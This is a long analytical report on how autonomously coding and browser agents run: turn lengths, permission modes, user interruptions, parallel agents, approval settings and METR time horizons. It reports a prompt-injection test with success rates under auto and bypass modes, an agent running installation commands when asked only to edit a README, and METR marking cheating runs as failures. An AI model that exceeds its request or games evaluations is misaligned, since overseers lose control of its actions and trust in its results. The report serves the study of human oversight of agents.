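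The argument is weaker than it looks, because a change that is sudden for each user can look gradual in the combined figure. Suppose a new model immediately lets people run much longer tasks, but only a tenth of users switch to it each week. The combined figure would climb for ten weeks, and a seven-day average would smooth it further. People may also need time to find out what a new model can do, so capability could drive the growth with a delay. Anthropic could test this by publishing a separate curve for each model.

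Jellyfish Research measured the models separately. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th-percentile turn stayed around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it started lower in mid-March 2026, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish concludes that new models let agents run longer.

But 90 minutes is within the range for Opus 4.6, so most of the jump had disappeared by late April. The first people to try a new model are often the heaviest users, and they may test it on their hardest tasks. A new model also has few turns to measure at first. If 5,000 turns ran on Opus 4.7 in its first days, only five would lie above the 99.9th percentile, and a couple of agents waiting for slow builds could move that percentile by an hour.

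The newsletter Latent Space also described a possible model effect in Anthropic's chart: a dip when the number of users suddenly doubled in January and February, then a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out. The timing fits a model effect, but a single rebound could have other causes.

Neither company can isolate the effect of better models, because several other things changed at the same time. Some of these changes make turns shorter. For example, Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. If a 45-minute turn consists of 30 minutes of model output and 15 minutes of tests, Fast Mode would cut it to 27 minutes, even though the agent would do the same work without human help.

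Subagents have a similar effect. Four ten-minute investigations take 40 minutes one after another but ten if four subagents do them at once. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. If models became faster or subagents more common during the autumn of 2025, the amount of work done in the longest turns would have grown by more than their length, which nearly doubled.

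Harder tasks have the opposite effect, but there is little evidence on them. Jellyfish found almost the same mix of work in long and short runs. New features made up 22% to 25% of pull requests at every run length, and bug fixes made up 25% to 27%, so people don't seem to reserve long runs for one kind of job. These categories don't measure difficulty, though, since a new feature can be one button or a whole payment system.

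Anthropic suggests that turns got shorter after mid-January partly because the number of users doubled, changing the mix of users, and partly because people returned to work after the holidays. They may have swapped open-ended hobby projects for more tightly defined tasks. If so, hobby projects probably also lengthened turns in late December and early January. Part of the peak of over 45 minutes would then have been seasonal, and the underlying growth since September would be smaller than the headline figure.

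Anthropic reasonably concludes that capability was not the only cause, but the smoothness of the curve is poor evidence for this. The decline in January is better evidence, since models presumably didn't become less capable then.

### The claim of nine times longer

Vorwerck reports Anthropic's August 2026 claim that, with auto mode, the time between interruptions increased ninefold "across all Claude Code usage".

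The claim uses Manual mode as its baseline, and removing that mode's prompts lengthens the time between interruptions even if the agent does no extra work. In the discount repair, the average interval would become six times as long. In a turn with eight prompts, it would become nine times as long, which matches the claim. The claim is therefore plausible, and it could be true even if turn durations haven't changed.

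Vorwerck reports a ninefold increase but doesn't give the two durations behind it. Run length could have gone from 20 seconds to three minutes, which would mean fewer clicks for a user who is still watching, or from five minutes to 45, which would give the user time to leave the room.

The article also doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated the figure. It could be a ratio of averages or of medians, and the two can differ greatly when a few runs last for hours. "Interruptions" could mean only permission prompts, or it could include questions from Claude, new user messages and perhaps notifications that auto mode has blocked an action.

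It's also unclear which users Anthropic compared. Auto mode was still optional when the article came out on August 7, and the people who adopted it may already have been giving Claude longer tasks. Many people in Manual mode had saved allow rules, which should make the gap smaller. Comparing the same users before and after they switched would remove much of this uncertainty.

In the companion announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, but again gives no durations. It also says that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Here too, auto mode may not be the cause, because enthusiastic users may both adopt it early and produce more code.

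The customers Vorwerck interviewed use auto mode for runs of very different lengths. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. His team gives such agents tasks with a measurable score, so the agent can check whether each attempt was an improvement. An engineer at Gusto works in bursts of about twenty minutes and wasn't looking for longer runs. He wanted to avoid permission prompts without the risks of bypass mode. For users like him, the time between interruptions could rise a lot without the agent running any longer.

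### Daily runtime

Total runtime is a different measurement and gives much larger numbers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up the runtime of all the Codex turns each user started in a day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent turns. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached an average of about 71 hours a day.

A day can contain 71 hours of turns because agents run in parallel and the researchers add up overlapping turns. That equals about three agents running round the clock, or seven running through a ten-hour working day. The daily total doesn't show how long any single turn lasted. The median total of 2.5 hours could come from one long turn, 35 turns at *TraceLab*'s average of 4.3 minutes, or 200 turns of 45 seconds.

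The percentiles also differ in that the 99th percentile for daily runtime is calculated across employees, while Anthropic's 99.9th percentile is calculated across individual turns, regardless of who started them.

Johnston and colleagues count gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as runtime, because a tool may be running. They exclude longer gaps, when the agent is often paused or waiting for the user. A permission prompt left unanswered for 25 minutes could add 25 minutes of runtime, while one left for 35 minutes would add nothing. Six 25-minute waits would add 2.5 hours, as much as the median employee's total runtime for a day. The researchers assign each turn to the day it begins, so a turn that lasts from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. adds seven hours to the first day. They leave out scripted runs and people who didn't use Codex that day.

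At OpenAI, daily runtime at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% after April 7, which implies that it started at about 38 hours. Lower percentiles grew proportionally faster. Some of this growth probably reflects a company-wide push to use Codex, which included training sessions and regular feedback. In departments such as legal and recruiting, the share of AI output that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month of early April. OpenAI employees also have no usage limits, so their usage is a poor guide to that of paying customers.

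Runtime was much lower outside OpenAI, where the median user ran agents only intermittently. Runtime at the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% among users on business plans and about 50% among those on personal plans. These increases could come from longer turns, more turns or more agents running at once, and a daily total doesn't show which.

Agents are idle for most of a typical session. *TraceLab*, from the University of Washington's SyFI group, reports that the average session lasted 7.5 hours, of which 6.8 hours were human thinking time, when the agent was waiting for its next message. That leaves about 40 minutes of agent activity, which fits the dataset's average of 9.2 requests at 4.3 minutes each. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but someone could reach that total through hundreds of short exchanges without ever leaving an agent to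 run for an hour.

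## Interruptions, questions and parallel agents

A developer can supervise an agent by monitoring it, without approving anything in advance. Suppose she uses bypass mode for the discount repair, so no action needs her approval. She follows the actions on her screen and presses Escape when the agent starts to change the refund code. The log records her interruption but not the monitoring that led to it.

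### Have experienced users changed how they supervise?

Anthropic argues that Claude Code users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to stop Claude halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when it goes wrong. The evidence comes from people who signed up after September 19, 2025. With experience, they auto-approve in more of their sessions (from about 20% to over 40%), but they also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still overseeing the agent, since someone who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt.

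Partly because of this conclusion, Anthropic recommends against rules requiring a human to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

But the two observations are separate averages, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40 of 100 experienced users auto-approve everything and never interrupt, while the other 60 approve by hand and interrupt in 15% of turns. The average interruption rate would be 9%, as in Anthropic's data, even though the 40 who gave up approval had not replaced it with interruption. Anthropic could check this by publishing separate interruption rates for turns with and without auto-approval.

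Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate, because they give the user more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, the rate would rise from 5% to 9% once turns lasted about 1.8 times as long, even if users watched no more closely. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. More corrections on harder tasks wouldn't necessarily mean that users were watching more closely.

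Even if the same people auto-approve more and interrupt more, they have given up many more prompts than they have added interruptions. At four turns a session, 100 sessions contain about 400 turns, of which newcomers would interrupt 20 and experienced users 36. Experienced users also auto-approve in at least 20 more of those sessions, so they lose the prompts in about 80 turns and add 16 interruptions. This may still be an improvement, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and someone who interrupts has at least noticed something.

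An interruption shows only that the user was paying attention in that turn. In the other 91% of turns, the absence of an interruption doesn't show whether the user was watching. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. The rate nearly doubled with experience, but from a low base. A low rate doesn't prove neglect, because half of all turns end within about 45 seconds and many of those probably contain nothing worth stopping.

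### Why users interrupt and why Claude stops

Anthropic had Claude identify the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table gives the most common ones on each side.

| Why users interrupt Claude | Share | Why Claude stops | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
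| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about a third (32%) of interruptions supply context or correct a mistake. Experienced users interrupt Claude in 9% of turns, so if that share holds for them, they supply context or correct a mistake this way in about 3% of turns. People who stopped Claude because it was slow, or because they already had what they needed, were clearly present but weren't preventing an error. None of the five reasons for interrupting is that Claude was about to do something dangerous, though some such cases may count as corrections.

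SWE-chat, the public dataset of coding sessions, includes a case where monitoring worked. A user asked the agent to update a README, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Baumann and colleagues also found that interruptions cluster where the agent moves from planning to acting. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that presents a finished plan, although such calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Some of these interruptions may be users rejecting the plan when Claude Code asked them to approve it, rather than users monitoring the agent as it worked.

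When Claude stops to ask a question, the user can steer it even if she wasn't watching. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Claude also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the count.

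SWE-chat found the reverse, with users interrupting in 4.5% of turns and Claude Code asking for clarification in only about 3%. The studies may differ partly because they count questions differently. SWE-chat illustrates these requests with the tool that Claude Code uses for structured questions. If it counted only calls to that tool, it missed any questions Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a reply. Its data loosely supports the link between difficulty and asking, since agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed and in 2.7% when the user wanted it explained or tested.

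Anthropic describes Claude as increasingly limiting its own autonomy as tasks get harder. Baumann and colleagues instead suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance, so that users have to make up the difference. Resolving this disagreement requires knowing how many questions Claude should have asked, which neither study measured. Researchers could investigate this by reviewing turns that went wrong and judging whether a question at the right point would have prevented the mistake.

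### Corrections after the agent has finished

Users push back on agents far more often after a turn than during one. In the first release of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in 44% of turns. In the September 2026 release the figure is 50.2%, with interruptions in 4.5% of turns and critical follow-up messages in 45.7%. These messages may correct the agent ("you changed the wrong file"), reject its work ("undo that") or report a failure ("it's still crashing"). The sample changed a great deal between releases, and rates within the September data were fairly stable from January onwards, so the increase doesn't show that users became more critical.

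The 45.7% is also a rough estimate. A small language model labelled the messages, and it correctly separated pushback from other messages 79% of the time when Baumann and colleagues tested it on 100 human-labelled messages. If it made both kinds of mistake at the same rate, the true share would be about 43%. If all its mistakes went in one direction, the share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The category also counts changes of mind as corrections, such as "Actually, let's do X instead", even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked.

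Pushback shows that a user looked at the result, but they may have ignored the agent while it worked. Users are also more likely to complain about faults they can see. Work on user interfaces, where a misplaced button is obvious, had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74%. Security flaws are harder to spot. Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or shared the work with them. But when Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code that users kept, they found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line where the agent had written nearly all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent pushback evidently didn't remove the flaws.

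### How much of the work involves a person

At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled over the same months, with Claude judging both difficulty and success.

This fall can coexist with the higher interruption rate among experienced users because the first figure is per session and the second is per turn. A user who interrupts 5% of turns in a 20-turn session interrupts once on average. If her sessions shrink to 10 turns and she interrupts 9% of turns, she averages 0.9 interruptions per session. "Interventions" may also include approvals, in which case employees who switched prompts off would have lowered the figure without steering Claude any less.

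Jellyfish Research measures supervision as the share of a turn during which the user is actively involved, and calls 30% or less low. Human involvement was low in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Much of this difference arises because the same amount of user activity makes up a smaller share of a longer turn. If the user types for one minute and the agent works for one minute, the user is active for half the turn. In a 94-minute turn, the user would have to be active for more than 28 minutes to exceed 30%.

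A user who silently reads along presumably counts as inactive, because telemetry can record only actions. Jellyfish Research also can't distinguish a user who interrupts from one who adds context, and many long turns include idle waits with little to supervise. The 83% is therefore weak evidence that nobody was watching, but it does suggest a lot of work for whoever reviews the result. Long turns with low involvement added a net average of about 11,800 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 for long turns with high involvement.

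Anthropic used Claude to examine nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models, and to estimate whether a human was involved in each. By Claude's estimate, a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds. Its researchers checked Claude's answers by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human when there was none. For example, a comment-moderation program gives the model text written by people, but no person is steering the program. If 10% of the calls in the 73% were such mistakes, the true share would be about 66%. The bound doesn't account for any review that Claude couldn't see, such as a customer's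 staff checking the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't observe.

In these estimates, human involvement falls as tasks get more complex, yet Claude Code users interrupt complex tasks more often. Both can be true because complex tasks take more actions. For example, if users interrupt 5% of five-action turns and 10% of fifty-action turns, the longer turns have twice as many interruptions per turn but a fifth as many per action.

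### How many people run several agents at once

A user who starts a second agent has to divide her attention. Johnston and colleagues counted Codex agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate conversations and overlapped for at least 30 seconds. In the week before June 11, 2026, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users never had two agents working at once. Most of the others never had more than two. Among OpenAI's own employees, only 10.7% never had two agents running at once, and 28.6% had five or more.

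These are peaks, so the 28.6% would include an employee who ran five agents for a minute on Tuesday and one agent for the rest of the week. METR calculated averages for seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The heaviest user averaged at least 2.32 agents, not counting subagents, during the time when any were running. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Someone who averages 1.05 and never runs more than two agents has a second one running for 5% of that time.

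OpenAI has also published higher figures for Codex. Its *The Next Era of Knowledge Work*, dated June 2, 2026, reports that roughly 50% of users run more than one task at once at some point in the day, up from less than a third. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, which draws on a report that OpenAI shared with the outlet first, gives over 60%, up from less than half in mid-April. Both the earlier and later numbers differ, so a single misprint can't explain the discrepancy. The published 50% is the safer figure, since Axios may have seen a draft that used a different definition or group of users.

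The daily share still looks too high next to the weekly data, in which only about a third of users outside OpenAI ever overlapped. Within a fixed group of people, the weekly share can't be lower than the daily one, because anyone who overlaps on a given day has also overlapped that week. Growth over time doesn't explain the discrepancy, since the weekly data is slightly more recent.

The most likely explanation is that the daily figure covers only people who used Codex that day. Suppose 100 people use Codex in a week. Of these, 36 use it every day and run parallel tasks each day, while the other 64 use it every second day and never run parallel tasks. On a typical day, 68 people are active (36 plus 32), and 53% of them run parallel tasks. The two figures would then be compatible, though it's a stretch to assume that all 36 run parallel tasks every day. OpenAI may also have counted overlaps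 that Johnston and colleagues left out, such as those shorter than 30 seconds. Only the weekly figures come with a definition, so they are the better evidence, and they indicate that most customers still had at most one agent working at a time.

### One person's attention among five agents

Suppose the developer gives each agent tasks that take ten minutes, and she needs three minutes to read each result and write the next request. With one agent, she can watch all ten minutes of work, but with more, she spends part of that time reviewing the other agents' work.

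| Agents | Reviewing time per 13-minute cycle | Time left to watch | Share of the agents' work she can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 7 minutes | 35% |
| 3 | 9 minutes | 4 minutes | 13% |
| 4 | 12 minutes | 1 minute | 2.5% |
| 5 | 15 minutes, more than the cycle allows | None | 0% |

With five agents in this example, reviewing takes up all her time, so she can't watch any of them work, and each agent waits about two minutes per cycle for her to reach it. With *n* agents, up to four, the share of their work she can watch is (10 − 3(*n* − 1)) / 10*n*. She could watch more if tasks were longer. If each of five agents worked for an hour and reviews still took three minutes, she could watch 16% of their work, but an hour's work probably takes longer to review.

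Her interruption rate would fall too. If she interrupts 9% of turns when she watches one agent throughout, and can interrupt only while watching, she would interrupt about 3% of turns with two agents. Interruptions could therefore fall because users run more agents, even if they trust each one no more than before.

Manual mode makes it almost impossible to run agents in parallel this way. The discount repair triggered five permission prompts, so five such jobs would produce 25 in a 13-minute cycle, or roughly one every 30 seconds. People who run many agents therefore have a strong reason to switch approval off, whatever they think of the agents' judgement.

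Some heavy users find managing agents a strain even without the prompts. Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, told Axios that it was like watching a gripping television series that keeps you up all night.

Parallel work can also make supervision look greater than it is. Suppose the developer sends one message to each of her five agents within ten minutes. A researcher who counts ten minutes of human time for each session would get a total of fifty minutes. METR avoids this by counting each ten-minute window once, no matter how many sessions the person typed in.

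The developer has no time to watch the agents, so she depends on them to alert her. Johnston and colleagues describe users who monitor several conversations and intervene when an agent needs clarification, review or correction. That works only if the agent asks and she is free to answer. In the example, if a question arrives just as she begins a three-minute review of another agent's work, she can't answer it for three minutes. Claude Code now reportedly picks an answer itself after 60 seconds by default.

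## Permission settings in browser and desktop agents

If the agent had ruined the discount code, the developer could have restored the file. Suppose she now asks an agent to book a train and a hotel for a conference. The agent has to fill in forms on other companies' websites, and she can't restore their records from a saved copy. She may be able to cancel the room, but the fare may be non-refundable, and she can't unsend an email that gives a colleague the wrong arrival time.

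Coding agents can often work on a copy of the project, as OpenAI's Codex does in its cloud tasks. A browser agent booking a hotel room has no copy of the hotel's booking system to practise on, so even its first attempt acts on the live system.

Clicks are also harder to sort into safe and dangerous than shell commands. A saved rule can allow one test command and block force pushes because the text of the commands differs. But an agent clicks both to enlarge a photo of a hotel room and to confirm the booking, and only the contents of the page distinguish the two actions. This may be why permission settings for browser and desktop agents often cover a whole website or application.

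### How much one approval covers

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work outside coding. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, it first tries connectors, which are direct links to services such as email and calendars. If those aren't enough, it uses a browser, and it takes over the screen only as a last resort. Anthropic prefers connectors because they are faster and more precise. They also allow the most fine-grained permissions.

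A connector offers separate tools for reading and for making changes, and the user can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". For example, a user could let Claude read their calendar without asking but require approval before it adds an event.

According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Anthropic's browser extension lets the user allow either a single action or the whole site. Even after the user allows a whole site, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

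When Claude controls the desktop, it asks permission before using each application. Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, but puts no sandbox between Claude and the applications it may use. Anthropic also warns that Claude's on-screen clicks and typing bypass the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. If a developer lets Claude open her mail program to look up a booking number, that approval may also let it send a message.

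Cowork and the Chrome extension have three modes, which roughly match Claude Code's Manual, auto and bypass modes. Despite their names, auto mode can be stricter than Manual mode. If a user in Manual mode has set a connector's sending tool to "Always allow", Claude can send messages with no prompt and no automated check. In auto mode, the same messages get an automated check, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*.

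The loosest mode, "Skip all approvals", keeps some limits that Claude Code's bypass mode lacks. In the Chrome extension, Claude needs permission in every mode to enter potentially sensitive information, and Anthropic prohibits it from creating accounts or permanently deleting emails even if the user allows it. A count of sessions in this mode would therefore not be comparable to Claude Code's bypass figure.

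Other companies require a person to act at different points. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent had to ask before consequential steps such as purchases, and the user had to keep watching during some tasks, such as sending email. To log in to a website, the user could take over the agent's browser and type the password. The Chrome extension often avoids this handover because it works in the user's own browser, where they may already be logged in. This is convenient, but it removes a point at which a person must be present.

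Mistral AI, a French company, bases its permission prompts on what an action does. Its agent, Work, operates through connected tools and, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Under this rule, Work would ask before sending the email to the colleague even if the user had already given it access to her mailbox.

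### Booking the trip in two products

For the developer's trip, the agent has to compare trains and hotels, enter her details on two sites, pay twice, download the train ticket and email her arrival time to a colleague. The table shows how many times she must act after making her request, assuming that she is already logged in everywhere, that both sites require details Claude treats as sensitive, and that Work has connectors for both booking systems. Those connectors may not exist. The first column is for the Chrome extension's older side panel, where Claude proposes a plan and the user approves it.

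| Step | Claude in Chrome, Manual, older panel | Claude in Chrome, auto, newer panel | Mistral's Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare trains and hotels | 1 (approve the plan) | 0 | 0 |
| Enter her details on two sites | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pay for the train and the hotel | 2 (she pays herself) | 2 (she pays herself) | 2 (approve each booking) |
| Download the ticket | 1 | 0 (automated check) | 0 |
| Email the colleague | 0, if the plan covers it | 0 (automated check) | 1 |
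| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Auto mode removed all five prompts in the discount repair, but it removes only two of the six here because Anthropic has made most of the other four mandatory.

The comparison would be very different in the newer side panel, which has no plan to approve, so Claude asks before each action in Manual mode. If the search takes 40 actions and the developer allows them one at a time, she answers 40 prompts before Claude reaches a form. If she allows whole websites instead, she answers one prompt for each of the three sites, and her total for the trip is eight. Moving to auto mode could therefore cut her inputs by half if she had been allowing whole websites, or by more than 90% if she had been allowing single actions.

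The count for auto mode may also be too low. Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* describes a prompt before Claude acts on each new site. If that prompt also appears in auto mode, the count rises from four to seven.

It's also unclear whether Claude or the developer makes the payments. The permissions guide prohibits Claude from making purchases in any mode, but Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says that Claude asks before a purchase, which implies it can go ahead once the user agrees. The developer has to act twice in both cases, but she is more likely to notice a wrong date when typing in a card number with the price in front of her than when clicking "Allow".

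In auto mode, the user gives nearly all of her inputs late in the task. By the time Claude asks to enter her details, it has probably already chosen the train and the hotel, the decisions she would care about most. In the older panel, she approves a plan before Claude has seen any prices, which is too early to help with those decisions. If the search takes fifteen minutes and the forms take three, the longest unsupervised interval is about fifteen minutes with either panel, despite the different totals.

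These counts come from the companies' descriptions of their products, and the counts for a real booking could differ. A hotel that requires an account would add a step in Chrome, because Claude isn't allowed to create accounts.

### Auto mode becomes the default outside Claude Code

Anthropic made auto mode the default for some browser users before it announced the wider change in October. In early August 2026, it described the extension's three modes without naming a default. By the end of the month, it listed auto mode as the default in the newer side panel. That panel went to Max and Team customers first, with Pro customers to follow over several weeks.

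Anthropic announced the wider change on October 22 for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, and it appears to have gone ahead, at least in part. By early November, Anthropic listed auto mode as the default on those plans and on Ultra, its most expensive plan for individuals. Enterprise customers still started in Manual mode.

Those defaults apply to a new version of the Claude apps that combines ordinary chat with Cowork. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the start of its rollout to September 16, and the rollout was still under way in November. Team customers have the new version only if their organisation has turned it on. Anthropic doesn't say whether the default also changed for people with the older version. The release notes, which run to November 12, don't mention the new default, so the exact date of the change is uncertain.

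Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can remove auto mode from Cowork, though Anthropic makes it available unless they do.

There is less safety evidence for this wider change than for Claude Code. Anthropic says it used what it learned from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the data in its announcement is specific to Claude Code. The experiment with paid testers therefore provides little evidence about emails, forms or bookings. For the Chrome extension, Anthropic reports that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the safety check, but it doesn't report how often they succeeded.

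The closest evidence comes from a prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs, in which some tasks involved a browser. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models succeeded. In bypass mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

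The 720 attempts were also repeats of only 72 different attacks. If repeats of an attack tend to give the same result, zero successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% for attacks of this kind. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attackers who targeted the current models might do better. But the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's own browser extension, which might have stopped some attacks.

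An agent can also reserve a room for the wrong Friday without any prompt injection. The automated check in Chrome compares an action with what the user asked for, but if she wrote "next Friday", either of two dates might look consistent with her request. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or consider returning to Manual mode, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

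### How people use these agents

It's unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI or any other vendor has published the share of browser or desktop sessions that run without human approval, or how long those sessions last. Anthropic's October update gives neither figure.

Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* explains that Cowork can send Team and Enterprise customers a record of each tool call, including whether a person approved the action or the software approved it automatically. These customers could therefore calculate what share of actions their employees approve by hand.

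Without such figures, it's unclear whether people treat these agents as they treat Claude Code. They may not, because software is unusually easy to test and review, as Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 study. In the discount repair, a failing test showed the agent that its first fix had broken refunds. If an agent picks a hotel an hour from the conference, no comparable test catches the mistake. Users might check more often as a result, or they might trust the agent too much because they see fewer of its mistakes.

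The users and their habits also differ. Someone who asks an agent to book four trips a year will never become as experienced as a Claude Code user with 750 sessions, but someone who has an agent collect invoices every day might.

People may also be better at judging approval prompts outside coding, because a message to a named person is easier to understand than a shell command. That may help explain why participants in Yan's experiment, who saw plain-language prompts, stopped far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did, although bad actions were also more common in Yan's experiment. If clearer prompts explain even part of the gap, replacing human approval with an automated check would give up more useful oversight in Cowork than it does in Claude Code.

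Leaving permission prompts unread can also be riskier with a browser agent, which may be working in the user's real email account from its first session. A user who rarely reads them in a throwaway coding project has little to lose.

Run lengths from coding are an equally poor guide to browser and desktop agents. A coding agent may spend most of a long turn waiting for tests. A browser agent waits for pages to load and may need dozens of clicks for a task that a connector does in one call. If Anthropic adds a connector for a popular travel site, booking runs could become much shorter without any change in how much users delegate.

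A change to Cowork in October would make any new trend in run length hard to interpret. For tasks that Pro, Max and Ultra users started on their computers before October 6, Anthropic says the session may have ended if the user closed the desktop app or the computer went to sleep. Newer tasks run on Anthropic's servers and continue without the computer, unless they need its files, applications or browser. Runs may therefore have become longer in October simply because closing a laptop no longer stopped them. Auto mode became the default for many of the same users within weeks, so comparing September with November couldn't separate the two effects.

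Scheduled tasks also complicate the figures. Cowork can build a sales report every Monday morning with nobody present, and the only human message may be months old. A published average would need to exclude these runs, as Anthropic does for scripted runs of Claude Code, to avoid combining them with runs that users chose to leave unattended.

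## Task length in capability tests and in users' requests

How long an agent runs is a poor guide to how large a task it can handle. METR instead measures capability with a time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

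### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to complete its tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, it counts as a one-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.

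METR then has the model attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. It checks the runs for cheating and normally marks any cheating attempt as a failure.

The third step, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes, is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from one minute to two is the same as from five hours to ten. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

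METR (2026) gives the formula in a post on its modelling assumptions. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success *p* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, this gives one half. Solving for *t* gives the time horizon at any success rate:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

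Task length always refers to human working time, not the agent's running time. If a contractor new to an online shop's code would need 40 minutes to fix a discount bug, METR counts the fix as a 40-minute task whether the agent takes twelve minutes or two. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a five-hour horizon may never have worked on a task for five hours.

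The developer who maintains the shop might fix the same bug in ten minutes. METR's contractors know little about a project when they start, so METR's task lengths probably overstate how long the work would take someone who knows the code.

A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help with only some tasks.

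### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives a *β* of about 0.58, which means the odds of success (successes per failure) fall by about a third each time task length doubles.

| Human time for the task | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
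| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The success rate rises slowly as tasks get shorter. Compared with tasks that succeed 50% of the time, tasks have to be almost eleven times shorter to succeed 80% of the time and about 40 times shorter to succeed 90% of the time. The 7 minutes at 90% is an extrapolation from METR's two figures, not a result that METR claims.

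The estimate of 90% success at 7 minutes could be wrong in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Both 7 and 27 minutes fall in that range, so the success rate at 7 minutes may be closer to 80% than to 90%, and the model might reach 90% only on tasks of a minute or two.

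METR's own analysis suggests that the 7-minute figure may be too low. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallower curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, and they would probably raise the 90% figure too.

Even the 289-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that its 80% horizon isn't an independent estimate, because a single two-parameter curve fits both easy and hard tasks. A model that improves at hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon.

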